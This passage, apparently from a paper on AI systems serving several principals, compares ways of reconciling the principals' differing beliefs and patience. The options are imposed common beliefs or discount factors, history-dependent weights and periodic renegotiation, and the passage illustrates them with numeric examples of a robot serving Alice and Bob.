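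When principals differ in their beliefs or patience, a designer can impose a common belief, impose a common discount factor, let the weights on their objectives depend on history, or renegotiate at intervals. Each option drops a different premise of the impossibility results.

| Choice | Premise given up | What is proved | What is conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impose common beliefs | Respect for unanimous preferences based on the principals' own beliefs | A fixed weighted sum then works | The imposed beliefs are better than the principals' own |
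| Impose a common discount factor | Respect for unanimous preferences based on the principals' own patience | With common beliefs too, a Markov reward on the given states is enough | There is a correct discount factor to impose |
| Let the weights depend on history | Fixed weights, and an objective that ignores the past | The agent can keep to a plan that respects everyone's beliefs and patience | The principals will let it do so |
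| Renegotiate at intervals | Time consistency at each renewal | With discounting, a long enough interval gives the first planner almost the full value | The principals will agree on the interval and on the new weights |

The loss from imposing common beliefs depends on how much the principals disagree. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* points out that even very slight differences can force a planner to follow one person if the planner must respect every unanimous preference exactly. But when the differences are small, any violations of those preferences are small.

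Suppose Alice puts the chance of rain at 52% and Bob puts it at 50%. Each values outcomes between 0 and 10, and the robot adds their utilities, using 51% as the chance of rain. If both prefer x to y, the robot can still score x lower than y, but by at most about 0.4 points on its 20-point scale. With forecasts of 80% and 30% and an average of 55%, the limit is about 6.7 points, a third of the scale. Nascimento proved a similar stability result for people who agree on probabilities, so small violations of unanimity need not worry a designer much in either setting.

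The better-informed-agent objection supports imposing beliefs when the agent's forecasts are better than the principals'. A designer can test whether they are better for weather, but hardly for a war that may never happen. So imposing beliefs is easier to justify for a household robot than for a system shared by states.

Small differences in patience can have large effects over time. Suppose Alice's discount factor is 0.99 a day, Bob's is 0.98 and the robot uses 0.985 for both. The robot then values a benefit 300 days away at about 42% of the average of Alice's and Bob's values for it. The error is negligible for tasks that last a few days, so a common factor may be good enough for a cleaning schedule, though not for a pension fund. Pitis asks whether there is an "objective" time preference that a designer could impose, and leaves the question open.

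Letting weights depend on history preserves the most premises but requires the most information. To track patience, the agent has to remember one number per principal. To track beliefs, it also has to know how likely each principal thought every observation was. That is feasible when the only observation is the colour of a cake. An office agent that reads thousands of emails would need Alice's and Bob's probabilities for each one. Neither could supply them, so the agent would have to model their beliefs, and an error in those models would shift the weights just as a real difference in foresight would.

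Renegotiation needs less information, because the principals only have to judge the next agreement. It also suits principals who don't trust each other over the long term. However, a principal who gives something up now for a later benefit can rely on that benefit only if it arrives before the next renewal.

The designer could use the method of Choo and colleagues at the renewals. They note that stakeholders often judge a proposal against the system already in use, so the designer could search for a lottery that every principal finds at least as good as the current policy. But if Alice's weight has grown to 95% by then, the current policy is already close to her favourite, and she can reject any change that would help Bob.
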